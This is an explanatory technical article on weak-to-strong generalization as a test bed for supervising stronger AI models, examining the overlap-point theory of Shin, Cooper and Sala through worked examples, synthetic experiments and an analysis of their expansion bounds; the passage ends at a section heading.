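# Selecting weak-to-strong training examples by overlap density

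## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weaker model, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers study it mainly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and using a small model to supervise a large one is a version of that problem that can be tested today. Researchers still disagree about why the larger model does better. Some attribute this to overlap points, which are training examples that contain both a simple pattern the weak model can use and a harder pattern only the strong model can learn. They propose collecting more of these examples.

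The experiment needs a task with known answers. SciQ, a set of school science questions, is a common choice. Researchers pair each question with a candidate answer, and the model outputs 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In an example from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the question is what forms when nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain, the candidate answer is "acid snow", and the true label is 0.

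Both models have already been through pretraining on a large body of general data, and the experiment adds a shorter round of training on the task (fine-tuning). It goes like this:

1. Researchers split the data in half and fine-tune the weak model, also called the supervisor, on the first half with true labels.
2. The weak model labels the second half. These predictions are the pseudolabels, and some of them are wrong. Often they are probabilities, such as 0.8 for "correct", and not bare yes-or-no answers.
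3. The strong student trains on the second half with the pseudolabels only. It never sees the true ones.

For comparison, researchers also train a copy of the strong model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best one could hope for from the student. The performance gap recovered (PGR) then places the student on a scale between supervisor and ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

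A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for DINO ViT-B/8, a much better vision model pretrained without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images. The DINO model reached 74.9% when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. The student thus gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A second, less capable DINO model reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, about 58%, because it reached just 63.7% with true labels. Comparing PGRs across different strong models can therefore mislead, since the student with the higher PGR may be less accurate.

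PGR can also be negative. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to supervise the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. With one popular training method, the student scored 62.2%, compared with the supervisor's 64.9%, which gives a PGR of about −11%.

### A stand-in for human supervision

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, introduced this experiment in December 2023. Developers align today's assistants largely by having people rate their output, which works as long as the rater can tell good output from bad. Nobody could do that reliably for a million lines of complicated code. There were no superhuman models to test on, so the team trained a large model on a small model's labels, with the small model in place of the human and the large one in place of the superhuman system. They expected the labels to bring out abilities the large model already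 had, not to teach it new ones. A model that can write complicated code, for example, presumably already has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user wanted.

The team tested base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, on three kinds of task. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies a human rater preferred, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. This result is discouraging because alignment by human ratings depends on reward modelling.

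Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analogy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, whereas today's large models haven't been specifically trained to predict what small models would say. Pretraining data written by people also contains competent answers to many of these tasks, so the ability may be easier to elicit than a superhuman one would be. The DINO experiment was partly meant to address the second weakness.

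*Trust Functions* (2026) still reports a gap between weakly supervised students and models trained on true labels. In the study behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on small open models and recovered 23% of this gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97%, but one of their better methods gave no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup. Other work from 2026 has moved on to reasoning tasks, where, as *Allspark* (2026) notes, methods often transfer the change that training made in a weak model but not the rest of its behaviour.

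### Why copying is the expected result

Training rewards the student for matching the weak model's labels, whether or not they are correct. A student that imitated the weak model perfectly, including its errors, would fully satisfy the training objective, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0. Burns and colleagues would expect this outcome if the training data were unlimited.

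On any test set, the student's accuracy minus the weak model's equals the share of examples that only the student gets right minus the share that only the weak model gets right. So the student can outperform the weak model only by disagreeing with it, mostly on examples the weak model gets wrong.

The student does copy some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that the two models agreed on test examples at a rate often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which would be impossible if they agreed only when the supervisor was right. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then began to fall within the first epoch. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels, which the set-up rules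 out. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, on theoretical grounds, and derives bounds in which the weak model's quality and the training objective limit the student.

How much the student copies the weak model's errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong at random. Most labels in any large group of similar examples are still right, and the wrong ones follow no pattern, so a student that learns the general trend will be more accurate than its training labels. Now suppose the weak model mislabels every sentence with a double negative. All the labels in that group are wrong in the same way, so more data of the same sort only makes the wrong rule easier to learn. Weak models' errors are closer to the second kind because they come from what the model cannot do.

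Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on SciQ. They represented each example as a list of numerical features and built weak models that used only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it. The student did not improve substantially on its supervisor. When they instead trained it on equally accurate labels with random errors, the student became much more accurate than the labels. In another test, they made the weak model trivial to copy by including its prediction in every prompt, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002.

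The first of these results matters most here because it shows that a student can have access to everything the weak model used, and much more, and still not outperform it. Yet ordinary language models do outperform their weak supervisors. Larger students even repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students do, although they have more capacity to fit them. Other factors must therefore determine whether a student outperforms its supervisor. Candidates include what pretraining has made easy for the strong model to learn, the form of the errors, and the contents of the training examples.

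### Labelling rules and linear probes

In programmatic weak supervision, an older way to get training data cheaply, the weak labels come from hand-written rules instead of a neural network. For product reviews, one rule might output "negative" whenever the word "refund" appears, and another might output "positive" for "love". Each rule is crude, many examples trigger none of them, and on others the rules conflict. A label model combines the rules' outputs into one pseudolabel per example. It gives more weight to the more reliable rules instead of taking a simple majority vote, and it estimates their reliability without true labels, from how the rules agree and disagree across the whole dataset.

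The label model serves as the weak model, and a network trained on its pseudolabels is the strong student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), the central work on overlap points, uses a label model called Snorkel with nine datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. The student network has only four layers, but it is stronger than the label model because it can learn from features of the example for which nobody wrote a rule.

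The experiments with language models use another simplification, the linear probe. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Training a probe is fast because the activations don't change, as they would during fine-tuning, so the model has to process each example only once.

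Training a probe on a frozen model also gives up some accuracy. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues got 72% on average from probes trained on true labels, against 82% from fine-tuning on the same labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true ones, accuracy was 78%. So fine-tuning, even on flawed labels, changes the activations in a way that makes the right answer easier to extract, and a probe on a frozen model misses that benefit. Shin and colleagues justify using probes by noting that the broad trends in weak-to-strong experiments looked similar with either technique, and probes are a reasonable choice for running many comparisons. Still, their language results concern what a linear classifier can extract from a fixed strong model, and don't show whether the same examples help as much under full fine-tuning.

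### Which data make the gain possible

Most attempts to learn more from weak labels keep the dataset fixed and change the training. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the pseudolabels. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For chess, they used a series of models, each labelling data for a somewhat larger one. Lang and colleagues describe later work that tried other objectives, repeated relabelling, and ensembles.

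These methods do not transfer reliably to other models. EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion). The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The group then tried several changes to the procedure, but none helped consistently. The confidence term did best, improving results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Shin and colleagues later used the same pair of models in their own tests.

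A few early experiments removed examples whose labels looked wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate. EleutherAI removed the 10% of examples on which a probe on the strong model disagreed most with the pseudolabels, and got worse results than with no filtering. Removing wrong labels may not be enough, because a correctly labelled example can still contain nothing that would help the student outperform its supervisor.

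Shin and colleagues ask which properties of the data allow a strong student to outperform the weak model, and how to get more data with those properties. Their advice to practitioners is "rather than focusing on algorithms, invest in the data", by which they mean sources rich in overlap points.

The work has two public versions. The first, presented at an ICML 2024 workshop on data-centric machine learning, had four authors, including Changho Shin, John Cooper and Dyah Adila. Its abstract included the overlap explanation, a simple theoretical result, and an algorithm that learns which of several data sources to draw from. It also reported that the approach beat random sampling by 2.4 points on one benchmark. The second version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, by Shin, Cooper and Frederic Sala, appeared at ICLR 2025. Its abstract omits the 2.4-point figure and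 adds a procedure for detecting overlap points in real data, where they aren't marked. It also adds a regret bound, which limits how far the source-choosing algorithm can fall short of always drawing from the best source.

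## How examples with both patterns teach the hard one

Shin and colleagues explain the student's advantage with a simplified model of the data, in which each overlap point contains an easy pattern and a hard pattern. The weak model usually labels these points correctly because of the easy pattern. By training on these labels, the student can learn that the hard pattern predicts them too. It can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern, on which the weak model may do no better than chance.

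### Two patterns, four kinds of example

Suppose a weak model for product reviews has learned that the word "refund" signals a negative review, and nothing else, while the strong model can also recognise sarcasm. Four invented reviews of a laptop show the possible combinations:

| Kind of example | Review | Input | What the weak model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | "I want a refund. It makes a great doorstop." | [x_easy, x_hard] | "refund" |
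| Easy-only | "I want a refund." | [x_easy, 0] | "refund" |
| Hard-only | "It makes a great doorstop." | [0, x_hard] | nothing |
| Neither | "It arrived on Tuesday." | [0, 0] | nothing |

Shin and colleagues write each example as a list of numbers, x = [x_easy, x_hard]. The first d_easy numbers hold the easy pattern and the remaining d_hard numbers hold the hard one, with zeros where a pattern is missing. The researchers mostly ignore examples with neither pattern. Overlap density is the share of examples that have both patterns, called overlap points, so 1,000 reviews with 300 overlap points have an overlap density of 30%.

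Researchers tend to call an example difficult if it lies near the boundary between two classes, if a model is unsure about it, or if the model's loss on it is high. An overlap point can be easy by all of these standards, because the weak model labels it correctly and often confidently. The categories also depend on the two models being compared. If the weak model could recognise sarcasm, the doorstop joke would be an easy pattern.

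The weak model has two error rates. On overlap and easy-only points, which contain the easy pattern, its error rate is ε1. On points without the easy pattern, it is ε2. Shin and colleagues then make three assumptions:

- A1: every example splits into easy and hard features, x = [x_easy, x_hard].
- A2: the weak model has no access to the hard pattern, so f_weak(x) = f_weak([x_easy, 0]). Deleting the hard pattern from an example never changes the weak model's output.
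- A3: ε1 is much smaller than ε2.

A1 is a simplifying assumption. A language model does not represent sarcasm and the word "refund" in separate blocks of numbers, and Shin and colleagues say that real data need not split this way. A2 is a stronger assumption, since a real weak model probably picks up a trace of many patterns it cannot use well.

Under A1 and A2, the weak model's input for every hard-only point is a list of zeros, so it gives them all the same label. If the two classes are equally common, half of those labels are wrong and ε2 is exactly 0.5. A3 is less strict, and the same paper's proof of the error bound needs only ε1 ≤ ε2 ≤ 0.5.

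### From pseudolabel to prediction

The weak model trains on true labels and learns that "refund" means negative. When it labels new reviews for the student, it correctly marks "I want a refund. It makes a great doorstop" as negative, based only on the word "refund". The student receives this label with the whole review, including the joke. After enough such reviews, the student has evidence that sarcastic praise tends to come with a negative label, and it can apply this to sarcastic reviews that don't contain the word "refund".

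Logistic regression, the simplest student one could use, makes it clear why the other examples don't help. Like a linear probe, it turns a weighted sum of its inputs, w_easy·x_easy + w_hard·x_hard, into a probability. During training, each example changes the hard-pattern weights w_hard in proportion to

(pseudolabel − predicted probability) × x_hard

On an easy-only point, x_hard is zero, so w_hard doesn't change. On a hard-only point, w_hard changes, but if the labels are random, the changes tend to cancel out. On an overlap point, the label is usually right, so most of the changes add up. Shin and colleagues conclude that the number of overlap points, not the size of the whole dataset, limits how well the student learns the hard pattern.

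This account has a gap, because by A2 the pseudolabel on an overlap point depends on x_easy alone. The student also has x_easy, so it could reproduce every pseudolabel, including the wrong ones, without using the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues treat the wrong labels as noise and rely on the well-known result that models can learn from noisy labels, but that result needs errors with some randomness in them. The guarantee in *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) requires two probabilities to add up to less than 1: the probability of mislabelling a given input if its true class is 0, and the probability if its true class is 1. When the label is a fixed function of the input, one of these is 0 and the other is 1, so the guarantee does not apply.

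The noise argument works for a student that can use only x_hard. Suppose that, among negative reviews, the exact form of the sarcasm is unrelated to whether the weak model mislabels the review. To a student that sees only the sarcasm, the labels would then be wrong at random, at rate ε1, and the hard pattern would be easy to learn. But a student with both sets of features must learn the hard pattern even though the easy one would be enough to fit the labels.

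Overlap points give the student an opportunity to learn the hard pattern, and how it trains affects whether it does. Students often learn it, because with limited data and training they use whatever features go with the label. But in the SciQ test described earlier, Burns and colleagues' weak models used only part of the feature list, which satisfies A2 by design, and the student gained little. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) also finds in a theoretical analysis that, with abundant data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose some of the gain if training goes on too long.

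### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A dataset has 1,000 points, of which 300 are overlap, 400 easy-only and 300 hard-only. The weak model's error rates are ε1 = 0.05 and ε2 = 0.5. Suppose that the student does exactly as well as the weak model on points with an easy pattern, and that it has learned the hard pattern well enough to reach 90% on hard-only points. On a test set with the same proportions, the results are:

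| | Points | Weak model correct | Student correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 300 | 285 | 285 |
| Easy-only | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| Hard-only | 300 | 150 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 815 (81.5%) | 935 (93.5%) |

The whole 12-point gain comes from the hard-only points. The gain equals their share of the data times the drop in the error rate on them, 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.12.

Hard-only points thus contribute nothing to training in this example, but the test set must include them for the gain to be measurable. Both models would score 95% on a test set made up entirely of overlap points.

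If the overlap points fall from 300 to 30 and the other 270 become easy-only, the weak model still has 700 points with an easy pattern and 300 without, so it still gets 665 + 150 = 815 right. But the student now has only 30 examples from which to learn the hard pattern, and one or two of those probably have the wrong label. How far the student's accuracy on hard-only points falls depends on how complicated the pattern is. If it drops to 60%, the student scores 84.5% overall. If it drops to 50%, the student scores 81.5%, the same as the weak model.

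So two datasets can differ greatly in how much they can teach the student, even if the weak model is equally accurate on both. Shin's blog post about the work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, makes the broader claim that adding overlap points has little effect on the weak model but improves the student dramatically. The effect on the weak model's labels depends on which points the new ones replace. If 100 overlap points replace 100 hard-only points in the original dataset, the number of correct pseudolabels rises from 815 to 860, because the weak model can now use the easy pattern on 100 more examples.

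### Whether hard-only points can teach the pattern

Shin and colleagues claim that the student can "only learn" hard patterns from overlap points, because the labels on hard-only points are too noisy. This is exactly right if those labels carry no information about the true labels, which means ε2 = 0.5 when the classes are equally common. When ε2 is below 0.5, the claim is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the specific values.

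Suppose each label is wrong at random with probability ε. A rule can disagree with a label in two ways: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. If the rule's true error rate is r, the two add up to

disagreement = r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

As long as ε is below 0.5, a better rule disagrees with the labels less often than a worse one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this to explain why picking the rule that best fits randomly corrupted labels can work. But the difference between the two rules' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ε when they are measured against the noisy labels. The table compares a good rule, wrong on 10% of points, with a useless one, wrong on 50%.

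| Label error rate ε | Good rule disagrees | Useless rule disagrees | Difference | (1 − 2ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 50% | 36 points | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 50% | 16 points | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 50% | 8 points | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 46% | 50% | 4 points | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The value of one label therefore scales roughly as (1 − 2ε)², shown in the last column of the table. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a lower bound with the same factor, in which the number of examples a learner needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², even if it receives them in quantum form.

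In the worked example with ε2 = 0.4, the 300 hard-only labels are worth about 12 correct ones (300 × 0.04) and the 300 overlap labels about 243, so ignoring the hard-only points loses little. After the cut to 30 overlap points, the overlap labels are worth only about 24 correct ones, and the hard-only points add half as much again. If there were 3,000 hard-only points instead of 300, they would be worth 120 correct labels, five times as much as the overlap points. Ignoring hard-only points is therefore least safe when overlap points are scarce, which is when one would most like to find more.

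This arithmetic leaves out one advantage of hard-only points. They contain no easy pattern, so the student can't use one to fit the labels and is more likely to use the hard pattern.

All this assumes that the errors are random. If they are systematic, an error rate of 0.4 can be misleading. Suppose 60% of the hard-only reviews are negative and the weak model labels every hard-only review "negative". Then ε2 is 0.4, but the labels are all the same and contain no information about the hard pattern. If A1 and A2 hold exactly, this is the only way ε2 can be 0.4, and Shin and colleagues' claim is still correct. Hard-only points start to teach the hard pattern when A2 fails a little and the weak model has some access to that pattern. This seems likely in real models, but you can't detect it from the error rate alone.

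### The synthetic experiments

Real data doesn't come with labels for the patterns in each example, so Shin and colleagues also tested the mechanism on artificial data, where they could control which patterns appeared. Each example belongs to one of two equally common classes and has 40 numbers, 20 for the easy pattern and 20 for the hard one. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² = 5. For overlap points, the means are [μ_easy, μ_hard] in the positive class and [−μ_easy, −μ_hard] in the negative class. The researchers drew μ_easy and μ_hard at random. In easy-only and hard-only points, the means for the missing pattern are zero, so its 20 numbers are random noise rather than the exact zeros of the simple model.

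The weak model and the student are both logistic regressions. The only difference is that the researchers set the hard half of the input to zero for the weak model. The student is stronger because it has access to more features, not because it can represent more complicated rules.

This is a favourable case for a linear model because Shin and colleagues' artificial classes are split 50/50. Cannings and colleagues studied linear discriminant analysis, another linear method, on normally distributed classes with randomly flipped labels. As the amount of data grew, its accuracy approached the best possible if the classes were equally common, but usually didn't if they were not. In one simulation with a 90/10 split and 30% of the labels flipped, it stayed below the best possible accuracy however much data it had.

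The researchers fixed the numbers of easy-only and hard-only points at 100 each and added overlap points five at a time. At each step, they trained a student on the weak model's labels and measured its accuracy separately on the three kinds of test point:

- On hard-only points, the student improved the most over the weak model, whose accuracy there was at chance.
- On easy-only points, the student started below the weak model and approached its accuracy as the number of overlap points grew.
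- On overlap points, the student also started below the weak model but eventually overtook it.

The mechanism predicts the gain on hard-only points. The worked example left out a second gain, on overlap points. These contain both patterns, and the student can do better by combining them because the noise in one half of the example is independent of the noise in the other. In a model like this, if the easy pattern alone allows 95% accuracy, adding an equally strong hard pattern raises the best possible accuracy on overlap points to about 99%.

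The student's average accuracy over the test points goes through three stages as the number of overlap points grows. With very few, the student can be less accurate than the weak model, even on easy examples. With more, it becomes more accurate than the weak model, and with enough, it approaches the accuracy of a strong model trained on true labels.

Shin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the other kinds of point. In one version, the student trained only on easy-only points. The researchers added five of these at each step and kept 100 hard-only and 10 overlap points in the dataset. The student's accuracy on hard-only points did not improve. In another version, the student trained only on a growing number of hard-only points, with 100 easy-only and 10 overlap points in the dataset. Its accuracy did not improve either, which the researchers attribute to the high error rate of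 the labels.

These controls rule out the objection that the student in the main experiment improved just because it had more data of any kind. But the design makes both results nearly inevitable. In an easy-only point, the hard half of the input is noise unrelated to the label, so there is no hard pattern to learn. In a hard-only point, the weak model's label depends on noise in the easy half, so the label is unrelated to the true class. The experiments confirm that the mechanism works when A2 holds and hard-only labels are at chance. They don't test ε2 = 0.4, where hard-only points could start to help.

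### Density and number

The main synthetic result plots accuracy against the share of overlap points in the data. According to an appendix, the student trained only on the overlap points. The data used to calculate the share also included the 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only points.

The student trains only on overlap points, so raising the overlap density also gives it more training examples. With 5 overlap points out of 205, the density is about 2% and the student has 5 examples for its 40 weights. With 100 overlap points, the density is 33% and the student has 100 examples. The experiment is evidence that more overlap points help, but not that a higher share does, because the student's accuracy would have followed the same curve without the other 200 points.

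It also suggests another reason why the student starts poorly on easy-only and overlap points. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor start to label noise, but a model with 40 weights and five or ten examples would do badly even with perfect labels.

The mechanism depends mostly on how many correctly labelled examples of the hard pattern the student gets, and a large dataset can supply enough of them even at a low density. A set of 20,000 points with a density of 3% contains 600 overlap points, twice as many as a set of 1,000 points with a density of 30%. But if someone can label and train on only 1,000 points, a random sample from the larger set will contain about 30 overlap points, compared with 300 in the smaller set. Density is the right measure when the number of points is fixed, which is the situation Shin and colleagues consider when choosing between data sources.

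The share of overlap points could itself matter if the other points did harm. A further synthetic experiment shows some sign of this. Shin and colleagues replaced some of the overlap points with easy-only points to imitate detection errors. The student did significantly worse once easy-only points made up 30% or more of the training set, which they attribute to the student giving too much weight to the easy features. But those runs also had fewer overlap points. Separating the two effects would require holding the number of overlap points constant while varying the number of other points. The experiments on real data partly address this by holding the size of the training set constant while the share of detected overlap points changes.

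## What the expansion bound proves

A student that has access to both patterns can fit every pseudolabel with the easy one alone. A proof that overlap points help therefore needs a reason why the student doesn't do so. Shin and colleagues take theirs from a framework that Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, developed for weak supervision in general. (They are a different group from the Lang, Huang and Li behind the "acid snow" example.)

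Suppose a student tends to give similar examples the same label, and many wrongly labelled examples are similar to correctly labelled ones. The student then can't copy the wrong labels without also getting similar, correctly labelled examples wrong, and training penalises it for those errors.

Not every student is like this. Lang and colleagues consider a crude rule that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and leaves reviews with neither word unlabelled. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, reproduce every label including the wrong ones, and learn nothing about the unlabelled reviews. A linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that maps texts with similar meanings to similar numbers, did better than the rule.

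Older theory could not explain that improvement. In this example, an earlier error bound for programmatic weak supervision is 4α(1 − α) on the labelled reviews, where α is the rule's error rate. If the rule is wrong 10% of the time, the bound only guarantees that the student is wrong at most 36% of the time. The bound also counts every unlabelled review as an error, so its guarantee on those reviews is worse than guessing.

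### Neighbours, expansion and robustness

Within one true class, such as the negative reviews, the weak model labels some examples correctly (S_good) and others wrongly (S_bad). It may leave the rest unlabelled (T), as a keyword rule does when its keyword doesn't appear. Lang and colleagues want to explain two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student makes fewer mistakes on the labelled examples than the weak model did. In coverage expansion, the student does well on the unlabelled examples, which it never trained on.

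The neighbourhood of an example x, written N(x), is the set of examples that count as similar to it. Similarity has to be mutual, but whoever applies the theory can otherwise choose how to define it. Two texts might be neighbours if one paraphrases the other, or if a model's activations for them are close together.

For overlap points, a useful choice is to make two reviews neighbours if they contain the same joke, whether or not they ask for a refund. Here is an invented graph of negative reviews. The weak model correctly labelled O1 to O4 negative because of the word "refund", but wrongly labelled H1 to H4 positive.

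| Overlap review, correctly labelled | Its neighbour among the mislabelled hard-only reviews |
|---|---|
| O1: "I want a refund. It makes a great doorstop." | H1: "It makes a great doorstop." |
| O2: "Refund, please. Lovely paperweight." | H2: "Lovely paperweight." |
| O3: "I'd like a refund. Best heater I own." | H3: "Best heater I own." |
| O4: "Refund me. It heats the whole room." | H3: "Best heater I own." |
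| (none) | H4: "The battery outlasts a short coffee break." |

Expansion means that every large enough group of examples in one region has neighbours that make up a large enough share of another region. In symbols, the data satisfy (c, q)-expansion on a pair of regions (A, B) if every subset U of B with P(U | B) > q has

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

Here B is the set of correctly labelled overlap reviews and A is the set of mislabelled hard-only ones. If q = 0.5, only groups of three or four overlap reviews must pass the test. The worst groups contain O3, O4 and one other review. They make up 3/4 of B, but their neighbours make up only 2/4 of A, since O3 and O4 share H3. The ratio is 2/3, so c can be anything below 2/3. If q = 0, smaller groups must pass too. O3 and O4 alone make up 1/2 of B and their neighbours make up only 1/4 of A, so c must be below 1/2. Raising q allows a larger c, but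 the theorem then applies to fewer students.

Robustness is a property of the student f. Let r(f, x) be the probability that f gives a random neighbour of x a different label from x. The student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η, so a student that is 0-robust at x gives every neighbour the same label as x. Earlier work with expansion required 0-robustness at most or all points, which is a strong requirement for an ordinary network. Lang and colleagues require only that r(f, x) be small on average. If the student gives different labels to the two points in 1% of random pairs of neighbours, it can fail to be 0.2-robust on at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of points.

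In exchange, the data must meet a stricter condition, called robust expansion. The neighbours must still make up a large enough share of the other region after any η share of the links is removed, where each link is weighted by how common its two examples are.

### From correct overlap labels to corrected hard-only labels

Shin and colleagues apply the framework to two specific regions: correctly labelled overlap points and mislabelled hard-only points. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the examples of one true class and uses three measurements of the student:

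- Δ_hard is the share of hard-only points on which it disagrees with the pseudolabel.
- Δ_overlap is the share of correctly labelled overlap points on which it disagrees with the pseudolabel.
- ν is the share of correctly labelled overlap points at which it isn't η-robust.

If the data satisfy (c, q)-expansion from the overlap points to the hard-only points, then

student's error on hard-only points ≤ Δ_hard + ε2 − 2cε2(1 − Δ_overlap − ν)

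The formal version, Theorem D.1 in the appendix, has the same inequality with more careful conditions. It requires robust expansion, but only from sets of overlap points that some student of the chosen type could get robustly right. It also requires that the share of overlap points on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel or isn't robust be at most 1 − q − ε1.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the weak model mislabels 45% of the hard-only points (ε2 = 0.45) and c = 0.6. On the correctly labelled overlap points, the student disagrees with 5% of the labels and isn't robust at another 5%. On the hard-only points, it disagrees with 40% of the labels.

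1. On a correctly labelled point, disagreeing with the label means being wrong. So the student is both right and robust on at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 90% of the correctly labelled overlap points.
2. The limit on bad behaviour makes this group larger than q, so it expands. Its neighbours make up at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the mislabelled hard-only points.
3. The student gives those neighbours the same label as the overlap points. Both belong to the same true class, so the label is right. (If η is above 0, the student may give some neighbours a different label, but robust expansion guarantees that enough of them still get the same one.)
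4. The student has therefore corrected at least 54% of the mislabelled hard-only points, which is 0.45 × 0.54 = 24.3% of all hard-only points.
5. It disagrees with the weak model on 40% of hard-only points. If 24.3% are corrections, at most 15.7% are new mistakes. Its error is at most 0.45 − 0.243 + 0.157 = 0.364.

So the bound is 36.4%, compared with the weak model's 45%. Shin and colleagues reach the same inequality through a longer derivation, but the last step explains the factor of 2. Every disagreement is either a correction or a possible new error, so each additional guaranteed correction removes an old error and rules out a new one.

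With c = 0.4, the same student is sure to correct only 16.2% of the hard-only points, and the other 23.8% could be new mistakes. The bound is 52.6%, which is worse than the weak model. The break-even point is c ≈ 0.49, where half of the disagreements are sure to be corrections.

The bound can also fail to show a real improvement. A student that gets every hard-only point right disagrees with the weak model on 45% of them. With c = 0.6 and everything else unchanged, the student's bound is 41.4%, although its true error is zero. With c = 0.5, the bound is 49.5%, so the theorem can't show that the student beats its supervisor. A bound above ε2 is therefore not evidence that weak-to-strong generalization failed.

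### Hard-only points without a pseudolabel

Labelling rules often give no label, and researchers sometimes discard labels that a neural weak model is unsure about. Theorem D.2 covers hard-only points left unlabelled in either of these ways. It reverses the direction of expansion, so any large enough set of unlabelled hard-only points that a student could get robustly wrong must have many neighbours among the correctly labelled overlap points.

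Suppose the student calls "It makes a great doorstop" positive. If it is robust, it also calls "I want a refund. It makes a great doorstop" positive. That contradicts a correct pseudolabel which the student did train on. A student that fits the overlap labels well can't have many such contradictions, so it can't have made many robust mistakes on the unlabelled points. The resulting bound is

student's error on unlabelled hard-only points ≤ ν_T + max(q, Δ / (c(1 − ε1)))

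where ν_T is the share of those points at which the student isn't robust, and Δ is its disagreement with the weak model on all labelled overlap points. With ν_T = 0.05, Δ = 0.05, c = 0.6, ε1 = 0.05 and a small q, the bound is 0.05 + 0.088 = 13.8%, far better than guessing. With c = 0.1 it is about 58%, which is useless for two classes.

The theorem as printed requires expansion to all correctly labelled points, but its proof uses expansion to correctly labelled overlap points. The proof needs this stronger condition because its argument would not work with neighbours that contain only an easy pattern.

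The reasoning in Theorem D.2 would apply to labelled hard-only points as well as unlabelled ones if the student were robust there and its mistakes expanded to overlap points. But the student has trained on the wrong labels for the labelled points, so there is less reason to expect it to be robust there.

### Overlap density does not appear in the bound

Shin and colleagues say their theoretical result shows that the benefit "is a function of the overlap density". Their appendix defines the share of overlap points in each class, but neither bound includes that share. Every quantity in Theorem 4.1 is a proportion within one region: the share of overlap points on which the student disagrees, or the share of hard-only points that the weak model mislabels. A dataset with 3% overlap points and one with 30% have the same bound if these proportions and c are the same.

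The overall gain depends on the share of hard-only points, as in the earlier worked example, but not on the share of overlap points.

The quantity c measures how well the overlap points cover the variety of hard patterns, not how common those points are. It is therefore not a proxy for density, although Shin and colleagues write of overlap density expanding "to a sufficient extent" when c is large. A thousand refund requests with the doorstop joke would raise overlap density but would not help a student that has to recognise the coffee-break joke. A few overlap points with varied jokes could give a larger c than many repetitive ones.

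In the formal version, a higher density can even make the expansion condition harder to meet. If overlap points become more common and mostly neighbour each other, a smaller share of their links goes to mislabelled hard-only points. Once that share falls to η, the definition of robust expansion allows all those links to be removed, and the condition fails.

Theorem 4.1 describes the whole population of examples, not a training set, so it does not account for the number of overlap points. Lang and colleagues describe a common two-step method in which researchers first relate the student's disagreement with the weak labels to its true error across the population, then use standard results to estimate that disagreement from a finite sample. Theorem 4.1 is the first step, and the number of overlap points would enter in the second. A version that included both steps could show how many overlap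 points a student needs before it fits their labels reliably, which is much closer to what the synthetic experiments varied.

### How much the assumptions already contain

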